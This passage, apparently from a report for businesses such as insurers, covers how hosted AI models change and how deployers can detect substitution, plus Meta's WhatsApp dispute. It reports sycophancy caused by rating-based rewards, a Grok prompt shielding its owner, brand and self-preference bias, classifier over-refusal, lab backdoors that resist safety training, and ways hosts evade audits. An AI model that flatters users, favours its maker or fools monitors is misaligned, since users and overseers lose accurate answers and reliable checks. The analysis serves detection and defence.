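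Published notice periods are not always reliable either. Google promises at least two weeks' notice for preview models, but in early 2026 it gave only eleven days' notice for Gemini 3 Pro Preview and then redirected the name to the next version. In another forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Flash deprecated without warning earlier than shutdown date*, developers reported that the model was returning a "no longer available" error ahead of schedule. The model came back soon afterwards, which suggests the early shutdown was a mistake.

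### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a clear case of new training making a deployed model worse. OpenAI finished rolling it out in ChatGPT on 25 April. Over the weekend, people posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and endorsing users' doubts and angry impulses. OpenAI first adjusted the model's instructions, then on 28 April began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

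OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The model did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but some expert testers had said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, so it relied on the test and trial results over the testers' impressions.

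A dated version of GPT-4o in the API would have protected a deployer from this, since its weights did not change. The API name "chatgpt-4o-latest" gave no such protection, because it was meant to follow whatever model ChatGPT was using. The episode also matters to deployers who use dated versions, because they will eventually have to move to a newer one. OpenAI's own tests missed a fault that ordinary users found in a weekend, so an insurer shouldn't rely on those tests to judge whether a new model will be too easily persuaded by a claimant's story.

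### Instructions the customer did not write

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. The insurer writes these instructions itself when it calls a model through an API. In a finished product, such as a chatbot or a coding assistant, the provider writes most of them and can change them in minutes without altering the model's weights.

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on unrelated subjects. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation early that morning, bypassing the company's usual review. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up round-the-clock monitoring.

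In July Grok posted praise of Hitler. xAI traced this to an update that had reintroduced old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the post Grok was answering and not to be afraid of offending people who were "politically correct". The update was live for 16 hours. According to xAI, the fault was independent of the underlying language model. Pinning the model's weights would therefore not have prevented it, but a company calling the same model with its own instructions would not have been affected.

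Less dramatic changes are harder to recognise. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that three changes had led to complaints that its programming tool, Claude Code, had become worse. On 4 March it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool respond faster, and reversed this on 7 April after users objected. A change on 26 March was meant to clear old reasoning from idle sessions, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, which made the tool seem forgetful until a fix on 10 April. An instruction to be brief, added on 16 April, reduced the quality of the code and was removed after four days. The API was unaffected. Because the three changes affected different users at different times, they looked from outside like one vague decline.

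### Classifiers and refusals

Providers retrain their safety classifiers as they learn of new attacks, and publishing exactly what changed would help attackers. A deployer therefore can't expect much notice of these changes.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), an early Anthropic study, reports tests of a pair of classifiers that screened a Claude model's inputs and outputs. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed for each answer by about 24%. An earlier prototype had blocked attacks well but refused far too many harmless requests.

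An average of 0.38 points would be negligible for most deployers, but extra refusals are unlikely to fall evenly. An insurer that covers chemical plants will send the model many claims about toxic releases, and might see most of its refusals in that one line of business. Anthropic's API marks a blocked answer with a refusal code that the insurer's software can count. If the model has instead become vaguer about assaults or poisons, the API returns no such code, and the insurer would have to read the answers to notice.

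### Routing, compression and faults in serving

Some products choose a model for each request. ChatGPT has done so since August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a router that sends easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a slower reasoning model. The router broke down for part of the first day, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that this had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". In September OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, which sent individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to models it considered better suited to them. Users who had picked GPT-4o noticed that a different model sometimes answered. API customers usually avoid such routing because they name their model, but they still rely on the provider to run the model they named.

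In August 2025 Anthropic's servers sometimes failed to do so. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three overlapping faults:

1. From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a longer memory. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% went astray. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September and finished deploying the fix about two weeks later.
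2. From 25 August, a misconfiguration caused some servers to insert stray characters, so that an English question might get an answer with a few Thai or Chinese words in it. Anthropic reversed this on 2 September.
3. Also on 25 August, a change in how the servers selected each word exposed a hidden bug in the software that compiles programs for Google's chips. The bug sometimes dropped the most probable word from consideration. Anthropic undid the change for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September.

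About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misrouted. Routing was "sticky", so someone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. As a result, some customers had problems for two weeks while others noticed none.

Users noticed the decline before Anthropic did. Anthropic's own tests missed it, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also slowed the investigation, since engineers couldn't freely look at the conversations in which things had gone wrong. Under zero data retention, the provider never stores a customer's prompts, so the customer may have to gather the evidence of a fault itself.

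Many users suspected that Anthropic had been saving money. Providers can compress a model by storing its weights with less precision, which makes it cheaper and faster to run but usually a little less accurate. Anthropic replied that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load. This is believable because its account is detailed and reflects too badly on the company's testing to seem like an excuse. Still, a bug and an undisclosed cost-saving measure look the same to customers, who need statistical tests on repeated requests to tell either from ordinary variation.

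The written guarantee does not exclude such faults. Anthropic promises not to update "the weights or configuration" behind a model's name, which seems to rule out compressing the model later. But it also tells customers who notice odd behaviour on a stable model that the most likely cause is a change in the infrastructure.

### Answers that favour the maker

None of the faults described so far obviously benefited the provider. A deployer might worry more about a model that steers users towards the provider's products, since a small bias would be profitable and hard to notice.

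The largest test, *The Invisible Hand* (Zhang et al., 2025), gave seven language models programming tasks from 30 practical scenarios, such as sending email or recognising speech. Most of the tasks named no supplier. The models mainly used Google's and Amazon's services in the code they wrote. In some cases, when given code that used one company's service, they replaced it with another's without being asked.

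This bias is real, but it more likely comes from the public code all the models learned from, where these services appear often, than from loyalty to the models' makers. The seven models came from several makers, most of which gain nothing when a customer picks Google or Amazon. The bias could still harm a deployer, for instance if a coding assistant moved part of the system to a supplier the deployer had never vetted.

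Kran and colleagues tested for self-promotion in *DarkBench* (2025). They gave 14 models from five companies 660 prompts designed to draw out six kinds of manipulative behaviour, including brand bias. A typical brand-bias prompt asks the chatbot to compare chatbots. Other language models then judged the answers. The paper concludes that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products. The test found favouritism in the answers, but it can't establish that developers intended it. A model learns a good deal about its developer from the developer's own publicity, and developers train it to know who made it. Either could tilt a comparison without anyone planning it.

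A related bias affects deployers who use one model to grade others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked models to score summaries written by themselves, by other models and by people in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The models tended to rate their own summaries higher than human judges did. Fine-tuning a model to recognise its own writing better also strengthened this preference. An insurer that used its current model to judge a trial of a rival model might therefore get results biased towards the current one.

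Evidence of intent has so far come from models' instructions rather than their outputs. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without approval, and the company removed it. The instruction shows that someone meant to protect the owner's reputation, whether or not the company agreed. Users could find the line because Grok would reveal its prompt, but a preference trained into the weights would leave no such text to read.

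Training can also serve the provider's interests without anyone intending it. A chatbot that flatters people may well keep them coming back, and the April 2025 update made the model more flattering because OpenAI had rewarded what users liked. In principle, a provider could also deliberately train a model to behave normally except in chosen circumstances. Researchers have built such models in the laboratory and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the hidden behaviour. There is no public evidence that a major provider has done this to its customers.

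### The case for changing a deployed model

A provider can degrade a working service overnight by changing its model, but it can also use changes to repair a faulty one. If providers never changed their models, the sycophantic GPT-4o would have stayed in place. In most of these incidents, customers wanted the provider to act sooner.

The same applies to misuse. If somebody finds a way to make a model disclose other people's information, or to take it over through text hidden in a document, every deployer is exposed until the provider responds. An insurer that reads invoices from strangers has a strong interest in a quick response. Giving two months' notice of a new classifier would leave deployers exposed during that time.

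Old versions are also expensive to keep running, because a model occupies memory on costly chips even when few people are using it. Anthropic says that it retires models to make capacity for new ones. It acknowledges the drawbacks, including for researchers who lose access to a model in the middle of a long-running study, and it has committed to preserving the weights in the hope of making past models available again. OpenAI said in an email, reproduced in the post *Deprecation notice* on its forum, that it was retiring a batch of models in 2026 to improve reliability and simplify model selection. Simpler selection benefits OpenAI at least as much as it benefits customers who had already chosen a model.

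OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after protests. OpenAI (2026) said that some paying users had needed more time to move their work, and set 13 February 2026 as the final date for removing it. By then, according to Fortune (2026), only 0.1% of ChatGPT's users still chose GPT-4o each day, but many of them were deeply attached to it and found its successor colder and more guarded.

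But OpenAI had admitted, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Willison also noted that someone already relying on the model for advice could find its sudden removal a painful loss. A critic quoted by VentureBeat saw the campaign to save GPT-4o as a symptom of its faults, because the model had become so good at pleasing people that they resisted its retirement. Extending access satisfied those users but also kept a faulty model in use.

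An insurer that froze its claims model would know how the model behaves and get consistent decisions from year to year. But if the model accepted a certain kind of forged invoice too readily, it would keep doing so, and fraudsters would have unlimited time to discover the flaw while the provider's engineers worked on newer models.

Few deployers can freeze a hosted model. A court in the dispute over the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude remarked that a buyer cannot stay on a frozen model. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity through its sales team. For most other deployers, pinning only postpones the change, so it matters whether two or three months is long enough to test the next model on last year's claims.

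## How a deployer can detect that a model has changed

An insurer that suspects its provider has compressed, rerouted or otherwise altered a model without renaming it has to tell a real change from ordinary variation. It has the same problem when it tests a new model on last year's claims. Some answers will differ from the old model's, but some would also have differed if the insurer had run the old model twice.

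Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The insurer collects one sample of answers from a reference, such as the model as it was in March, and another from the live service. The null hypothesis is that both samples come from the same model. The false alarm rate, α, is the probability that the test reports a change when there has been none. The tester chooses it in advance, often at 5%. Power is the probability that the test detects a real change, and it rises with the size of the change and the number of answers collected.

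### How many claims a test needs

Suppose the insurer has 500 old claims whose correct outcomes it knows. The model sorts 90% of them correctly in March and 87% in May. The z score divides the difference by the amount that chance alone would typically produce:

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n) = 0.03 / 0.0202 ≈ 1.5

p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, p is their average and n is the number of claims in each run. The score must be at least 1.96 to be significant at the 5% level, so the insurer cannot conclude that anything has changed. If the model's true accuracy had dropped from 90% to 87%, a test of this size would detect the drop only about a third of the time. A three-point drop still matters, because an insurer with 100,000 claims a year would sort 3,000 more of them wrongly.

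To find how many claims it needs, the insurer also chooses the power it wants. For 80% power at the 5% level, the formula is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With accuracies of 90% and 87%, the formula gives about 1,770 claims per run. Because the difference in accuracy is squared in the denominator, halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of claims needed to detect it.

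The insurer can often use fewer claims if it runs the same ones both times and counts only those whose result changed. Suppose that 25 of the 500 claims went from right to wrong and 10 went from wrong to right. The paired score, known as McNemar's test, is (25 − 10)/√(25 + 10), or about 2.5, which is high enough to count as a detection. If the model's answers are less repeatable and the counts are 60 and 45, the score drops to about 1.5.

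Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. An insurer that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year from a model that never changes, and one that tests every hour should expect more than 400. Regular monitoring therefore needs a much lower false alarm rate per test, which either reduces the test's power or requires more samples.

### Comparing whole answers

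An accuracy score records only whether each answer is right, so a model's wording or reasons could change considerably without affecting the score. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposed comparing the full range of answers with those from a reference, and first defined model equality testing as a formal problem. The reference can be a set of published weights or the same service at an earlier date.

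Their test measures how similar pairs of answers to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which both have the same token. It then combines three averages:

distance = similarity within the reference + similarity within the live service − 2 × similarity between them

If both samples come from the same model, answers resemble each other as much across the samples as within them, and the distance is close to zero. To estimate how large a distance chance alone could produce, the tester mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the distance for each split. If the real distance exceeds 95% of the distances from the random splits, the tester concludes that the samples differ.

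The test had a median power of 77.4% against alterations such as compression and watermarking when it used 25 prompts and ten answers to each. Gao and colleagues then used it on 31 commercial services that hosted Meta's open-weight Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven did not match the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Programming and instruction prompts exposed more mismatches than prompts asking the model to continue a Wikipedia passage, so a deployer has good reason to test with prompts typical of its own work.

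### Ranks, obscure facts and tool choices

Asking for ten answers to the same prompt produces a pattern that a dishonest host might recognise. The rank-based uniformity test, which Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, sends each prompt only once:

1. The auditor takes 100 prompts from real conversations and gets one answer to each from the service.
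2. It runs the published weights on its own machine and generates 100 answers to each prompt.
3. It scores every answer by how predictable the local model finds its words. The score is the average logarithm of each token's place in the local model's ranking of likely next tokens.
4. For each prompt, it works out what fraction of the local answers score lower than the service's answer, breaking ties at random.

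If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the local ones, so the 100 fractions should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts them from smallest to largest, r₁ to rₙ, and measures their departure from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that replaced anything from none to all of their answers, and averaged the test's power over those shares. Average power was between 0.86 and 0.90 against hidden instructions meant to disable a model's safeguards, and between 0.39 and 0.64 against heavy compression to 4 bits per weight. It was about 0.05, no better than the false alarm rate, against milder 8-bit compression of Google's Gemma and Mistral's 7B model. A host that wanted to save money without being noticed would probably choose 8-bit compression.

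The rank test needs downloadable weights, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting, which checks whether a reseller supplies the model it advertises, using the maker's official service as the reference. The method relies on questions at the edge of a model's knowledge. Good models all answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure ones may change each time. For some questions in between, one model consistently gives an answer that others don't. The answer doesn't have to be right, because the auditor checks only whether it recurs.

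The auditor first has the official service propose numerical facts in 15 fields, including chemistry and astronomy. One is the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane, which GPT-5.4 gives as 126°C. The auditor then asks about each fact repeatedly under different settings and keeps the questions with stable answers. It can also drop questions that a small, cheap model answers the same way.

Next it sends the remaining questions to the official service again and measures how often the answers differ from the earlier ones. From this it calculates p₀, a cautious upper estimate of the normal mismatch rate. Finally it sends the same questions to the reseller and counts the mismatches. It reports a different model if a mismatch rate of p₀ would have less than a 5% chance of producing at least that many.

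For example, the test for Claude Sonnet 4.6 used 224 questions, and the model gave inconsistent answers to 1.3% of them. That makes p₀ about 4.4%, and a reseller would fail with mismatches on 16 or more questions, about 7% of the total.

Fang and colleagues tested every pairing of 16 commercial models. In 155 pairings, a seller would have had an economic reason to substitute one model for the other, because the substitute was cheaper or in the same price tier. The method detected all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. With only 16 controls, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 17%, but a September round added 28 more without a false alarm, which lowers that limit to below 7%. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67. Seven of 28 services on six resale platforms failed, and six of those seven were sold as Claude models.

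The wide margin that keeps honest resellers from being flagged also makes the method miss small changes. Fang and colleagues tested nine services that ran compressed versions of two models, and the method flagged none of them. McNemar's test on the same answers found a difference in three of the five services running GLM-4.7, one of the two models. A deployer worried about compression should therefore use this paired test, even though it will raise more alarms.

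Text-based tests have less text to compare when a model acts as an agent, because some services return only its tool calls, the structured requests by which it operates other software. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, September 2026) instead compares which tools the model chooses. The auditor gives the model a neutral request, such as sending an email, and several tools that would do the job equally well. The auditor randomizes the order of the tools each time so that a preference for Gmail over Outlook, for example, doesn't depend on which comes first. With 20 such situations and 50 attempts at each, an audit takes 1,000 requests. The auditor then calculates how often the reference and the live service pick each tool, takes the squared distance between the two sets of frequencies, and judges that distance by the same kind of shuffling that Gao and colleagues use.

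Wang and colleagues tested AgentProv on all 630 pairs of 36 released versions of open-weight models. It distinguished every pair and never reported a difference between two samples from the same version. The tests by Gao's and Zhu's groups also distinguished all 630 pairs. AgentProv's advantage over them is that it raises fewer false alarms when a host adds its own instructions.

### Why a provider's own changes are harder to catch

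The methods differ most in the reference they need, and this determines whom a deployer can check with them.

| Method | Reference | Requests to the live service | Best suited to checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | Published weights, a trusted service or past samples | 250 | Hosts of open-weight models; any provider over time |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Published weights, run locally | 100 | Hosts of open-weight models |
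| Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting | The official service, or its stored answers | 105 to 681 questions, ten per request | Resellers |
| AgentProv | Published weights or the official service | 1,000 | Hosts and resellers |
| Log-probability tracking | Past samples | 10 | Any provider over time, if it returns log probabilities |
| Border inputs | Past samples | 15 | Any provider over time, if the deployer can set the temperature |

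An auditor can check a company's hosted Llama model against Meta's weights, and a reseller's Claude model against Anthropic's service. In both cases someone other than the host or reseller supplies the reference, and the auditor can collect more samples from it. If an insurer that uses Claude suspects Anthropic itself, the official service is both what is being tested and the reference. The insurer's only independent evidence is then what it recorded before the change, which it cannot collect afterwards.

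Comparing the same model across sellers can help a little. Fang and colleagues checked Claude Sonnet 4.6 through five provider routes and found nearly equal mismatch rates, from 5.75% to 6.44%. If one route later diverged from the others, the insurer would know something had changed there. But if Anthropic altered the model everywhere at once, all the routes would still agree.

Past samples can be cheap to collect. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, together with log probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigned to each of the leading candidates. The test averages these over ten requests and compares them with earlier averages. In experiments on deliberately altered open models, it detected changes as small as one step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices,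 hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for a less sensitive 100-question multiple-choice test. The method made it practical to monitor 189 services every hour for more than four months.

However, only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI offered them in March 2025 and Anthropic did not.

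If a service returns only text, a deployer can look for "border inputs", prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At temperature zero, where a model always picks its top choice, tiny numerical differences determine which one it picks, so repeated requests produce a mixture of both. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, and one of the answers disappears. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports eight lasting changes among 53 services monitored this way for 23 days. The public changelog of one host, Together AI, confirmed that the company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly monitoring would have cost $0.52 per service per year on average.

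These were mostly cheap services, and the method may be harder to use on the leading providers' models. The tester must set the temperature at or near zero, but Anthropic has removed the temperature setting and Google has deprecated it. The method also fails when a model reasons before answering and the service hides the reasoning, because the tester never sees the model's first token.

A deployer can also check a provider over time by storing a model's answers to obscure questions and asking the same questions later. Fang and colleagues did this with their 16 models for nine weeks, and all 16 were stable for the first seven. In the ninth week, the large Qwen3.5 model's mismatch rate had risen from 1.7% to 7.8%, and they reproduced the shift on the official API. After 179 days they retested 11 services, and GLM-5's rate had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%. An outsider can therefore detect drift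 in a maker's own service, though these results don't show what caused the drift or whether the models had become worse at anything useful.

An insurer could run a small check every day and keep a larger test built from its own claims. If the daily results change and stay changed, it would rerun the claims to see whether its decisions are affected. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the provider had broken its promise about a pinned version, because the cause may be the software around the weights.

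### False alarms and evasion

If a provider adds its own system prompt, a test can wrongly report that the model has been replaced. Wang and colleagues changed only the system prompt on five open-weight models, using a single blank space, a short stock phrase and a longer customer-service text. In the resulting 15 trials, the test by Gao's group wrongly reported a different model ten times, the rank test eight times and AgentProv once. Fifteen trials on small models are not enough to establish exact rates, but the blank space alone caused Gao's test to give the wrong result on three of the five models. Hidden additions to prompts also seem to be common. Of 75 services that Wang and colleagues examined on OpenRouter, 44% counted a different number of tokens in a prompt than the model's official format would produce.

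Whether this is a false alarm depends on what the deployer wants to know. A test that ignores system prompts is better for somebody auditing a reseller to find out whether it has swapped the model. The insurer cares about how the service sorts its claims, so it still needs its test on claims. A new hidden instruction to be cautious about injuries could change many of those decisions without changing the model's choice between Gmail and Outlook, and AgentProv would then correctly report that the model is the same.

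Providers can also give special treatment to queries that look like audits. Cai and colleagues describe a host that compares incoming prompts with known benchmarks, answers the matches with the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for everything else. Deployers usually defend against this by keeping their test questions private and replacing them regularly. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's tool choices in 48 situations, it passed the audit on those but failed it on 12 new ones. An insurer has an advantage because its old claims look exactly like its normal traffic. But each test with them sends real people's details to the provider again, so the insurer should remove or replace those details first.

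Mixing is harder to counter. A seller could use the genuine model for some requests, chosen at random, and a substitute for the rest. AgentProv stopped detecting the substitution of GPT-5.4-mini for GPT-5.4 once GPT-5.4 handled 40% of requests. With two rounds of questions, Fang and colleagues' method caught budget substitutes 95% of the time when the substitutes handled 15% to 34% of requests, depending on the pair of models. Both forms of evasion require deliberate deceit, so they matter more with an anonymous reseller than with a large provider that has a reputation to lose and can usually make the changes it wants under its contract.

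Harmless numerical variation causes a third kind of error. Chauvin and colleagues recorded GPT-4.1's log probabilities for the prompt "x" over two weeks and found that they fluctuated around a steady average. Computers process requests from many customers in batches, and the size and make-up of each batch slightly affect the arithmetic, as can the chip used. A deployer should therefore collect its baseline over several days and at different hours, and measure the service's normal variation before looking for a change.

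Formatting can mislead a test too. Gao's test rejected one host of a Mistral model 100% of the time. Zhu and colleagues then noticed that the host left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. When they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of unofficial resellers, warns that passing an equality test does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. For example, an insurer that tests a model only on claims for burst pipes would not detect a change in how it handles arson claims.

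### Why these tests cannot reveal a change in data use

These tests all compare the answers a service gives to particular prompts. In Cai and colleagues' notation, the null hypothesis is that P_actual(y|x) equals P_spec(y|x), where x is the prompt and y the answer. The equation does not cover what happens to x afterwards. A provider that deletes a claim at once and one that keeps it for five years can return answers with identical distributions. The power of any such test then equals its false alarm rate, however many claims the insurer sends.

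Training on the insurer's traffic might eventually leave a trace in a later model. To look for one, the insurer could plant invented claims in its traffic and see whether later models repeat their details. A match would be strong evidence of training, but finding none would prove little, because models don't reproduce most of their training data. Storage and human reading leave no trace in any model's answers, so checking for them requires evidence from inside the provider's systems, such as an independent audit or attestation (cryptographic evidence of which software a remote machine is running).

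## How platforms and AI companies have changed access, eligibility and price

A deployer can tell without a statistical test that it has lost access to a service or that the price has doubled, but it has little control over how long it gets to react or whether anyone can make the supplier reverse the change. AI companies have only a short history of such changes, so much of the evidence comes from older software platforms. In the best-documented recent case, which involves both a software platform and AI companies, Meta announced in October 2025 that it would shut other companies' AI assistants out of WhatsApp, its messaging service. Eight months later the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, ordered Meta to let them back in for free.

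### Meta's ban on rival assistants

Businesses use the WhatsApp for Business API to exchange messages with WhatsApp users. An airline can send boarding passes through it, and an insurer can take claims. Meta opened it to businesses of all sizes in May 2022, and AI companies soon began offering general-purpose assistants through it. According to *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)* (Schrepel, 2026), the Spanish assistant Luzia arrived in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024, Meta did not charge businesses for replying to users who had written first. The messages assistants send are almost all replies, so AI companies could use WhatsApp for free.

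On 15 October 2025 Meta changed its WhatsApp terms to exclude AI companies whose technology was the "primary rather than incidental or ancillary functionality" on offer, as quoted in PPC Land's *EU accuses Meta of using fees to keep AI rivals off WhatsApp* (2026). An insurer could keep its claims chatbot, because the chatbot only supports its insurance business, but OpenAI could not keep ChatGPT on WhatsApp. The ban applied to new assistants immediately and to existing ones from 15 January 2026, after which Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, had no rival assistants on WhatsApp.

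When OpenAI announced that ChatGPT was leaving WhatsApp, it said more than 50 million people had used the chatbot there. OpenAI and Microsoft could send their users to their own well-known apps. Smaller companies such as Luzia probably had more to lose, since they depend more on reaching people in an app those people already use.

Meta argued that the chatbots placed a technical burden on its systems and that their makers could reach people through app stores, search engines and operating systems, according to Parameter's *WhatsApp opens to competing AI assistants in Europe under paid access model*. The argument about other channels is somewhat persuasive, because ChatGPT became popular without WhatsApp. The argument about technical burden is hard to reconcile with Meta's next step, offering the same access for a fee.

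### A fee in place of the ban

Italy's competition authority, which was already investigating Meta for building Meta AI into WhatsApp, acted first. In December 2025 it ordered Meta to keep WhatsApp open to rivals in Italy. Brazil's authority issued a similar order in January 2026. One court suspended that order, and another restored it in March. The European Commission opened its own investigation on 4 December and warned Meta on 9 February that it might impose interim measures, which are temporary orders, while it investigated.

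On 4 March Meta replaced the European ban with a charge for each message an assistant sent. Rates ranged from €0.0490 to €0.1323 depending on the country, according to ChatAI's *Meta Lets AI Chatbots Run on WhatsApp in Europe* (2026). Meta therefore charged three times for an answer split into three messages.

Those rates add up because conversations with an assistant are long. A company whose assistant sent one person 200 messages in a month would owe Meta between €9.80 and €26.46 for that person, roughly what a leading AI company charges for a monthly subscription. Most people who use assistants pay nothing, and the company would also pay for the computing. In a later price comparison for Brazil, Meta (2026) put the cost of generating a simple AI reply at about two US cents, so even the lowest European fee was more than double the cost of the answer.

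The fee also applied only to AI companies. The March version of Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) confirmed that other businesses could still reply to users for free. If an airline's chatbot and ChatGPT sent a user the same reply, Meta would charge only for ChatGPT's.

On 15 April the Commission told Meta that, in its preliminary view, the fee had the same effect as the ban. A high enough fee drives out rivals by making them lose money on every conversation. Meta AI faced no comparable charge from an outside company, so it could stay whatever the price. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, later said that the fee was "not economically sustainable for competitors", although Chan (2026), in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, notes that she gave no further details.

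Meta replied that the Commission was helping some of the largest companies in the world to use a paid product for free. Mobile World Live's *EU warns Meta on WhatsApp AI fee policy* quotes Meta's example of a small French bakery that pays to take croissant orders on WhatsApp and would be "picking up the tab for OpenAI". The example was weak because, although Meta charged businesses for marketing and some other messages at the time, a bakery paid nothing to reply to a customer's order. OpenAI had also paid nothing before October 2025.

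In May, Meta offered rivals a month of free access (Hancock, 2026, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*). The Commission went ahead with its order anyway, presumably because Meta could have ended a voluntary offer at any time.

### The Commission's order and Meta's appeal

The order of 9 June 2026 required Meta to restore, within five working days, the terms that had applied before 15 October 2025, including free access. The European Commission could impose this before proving its whole case because interim measures require only an infringement "at first sight" and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition. In *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), the Commission reasoned that Meta had probably dominated the market for consumer messaging apps in Europe since at least January 2023. In its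 view, Meta had abused that position by closing an interface that it had built for other companies and previously opened to them, while the market for assistants was still young enough for small companies to challenge large ones.

Meta's legal position was weaker because it had already let AI assistants use WhatsApp. A company may generally refuse to share what it has built unless competitors cannot do without it, but the law firm Steptoe explains that an authority can find an abuse more easily when a dominant company withdraws access it has already given. Steptoe still expects the main case to depend partly on whether assistants need WhatsApp or merely find it useful. Punishing withdrawal more readily than refusal might also lead a cautious company never to open its next interface.

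The order lasts until the investigation ends or June 2029, whichever comes first (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover and add daily penalties. The Commission has rarely imposed interim measures. Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026) lists only two earlier cases this century, against the health-data company IMS Health in 2001 and the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. A court suspended the IMS Health order within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew it.

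Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May. The Commission published its full decision on 20 October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. Schrepel considers the zero price unprecedented for a Commission order of this kind and points out that the decision does not settle what Meta could lawfully charge. If the court upholds the order, Meta could still try a lower fee once the investigation is over.

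Meta has lifted its ban on general-purpose assistants only where authorities have forced it to, and the ban remains in most of the world. The 15 October version of its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) says that AI companies may offer these assistants only in markets where the law requires Meta to allow them. Meta has charged them nothing in the European Economic Area since 13 May or in Türkiye since 15 October, but it still charges them in Brazil.

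Existing assistants in most of Europe were therefore shut out for about eight weeks, had to pay for the next nine, and have had free access since. Although that is quick for competition enforcement, it is a long time for a start-up. After the June deadline, Steptoe could not confirm whether access had been restored. A company that had already dropped its WhatsApp service would have had to decide whether to rebuild it for an arrangement that a court might overturn.

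In the meantime Meta raised prices for everyone else. On 1 July it announced that from 1 October it would charge all businesses for the replies that had been free since November 2024, and it published the new rates by 1 September. Meta would stop delivering replies from any business that connected directly to WhatsApp and had no payment method on file by the end of September. The bakery now pays to answer a customer whom OpenAI can answer for free, so Meta's complaint is stronger than when Meta first made it. An insurer with a WhatsApp claims chatbot is in the same position as the bakery. It kept its access throughout and received three months' notice of the charge and one month's notice of the amount, but no order from Brussels protects it.

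### Four disputes from 2023

On 12 September 2023 Unity, which makes software for building video games, announced that from 1 January 2024 it would charge studios for each new install of a game that had passed revenue and install thresholds. Studios on the cheapest plans would owe the top rate, $0.20 per install, after $200,000 in annual revenue and 200,000 installs. At that rate, five million new installs would cost $1 million. Games already on sale would be covered too, and studios could not rebuild them on another company's software in the sixteen weeks before the fee took effect. The fee threatened makers of free games most, because they earn money from a small share of players but would have paid for all of them.

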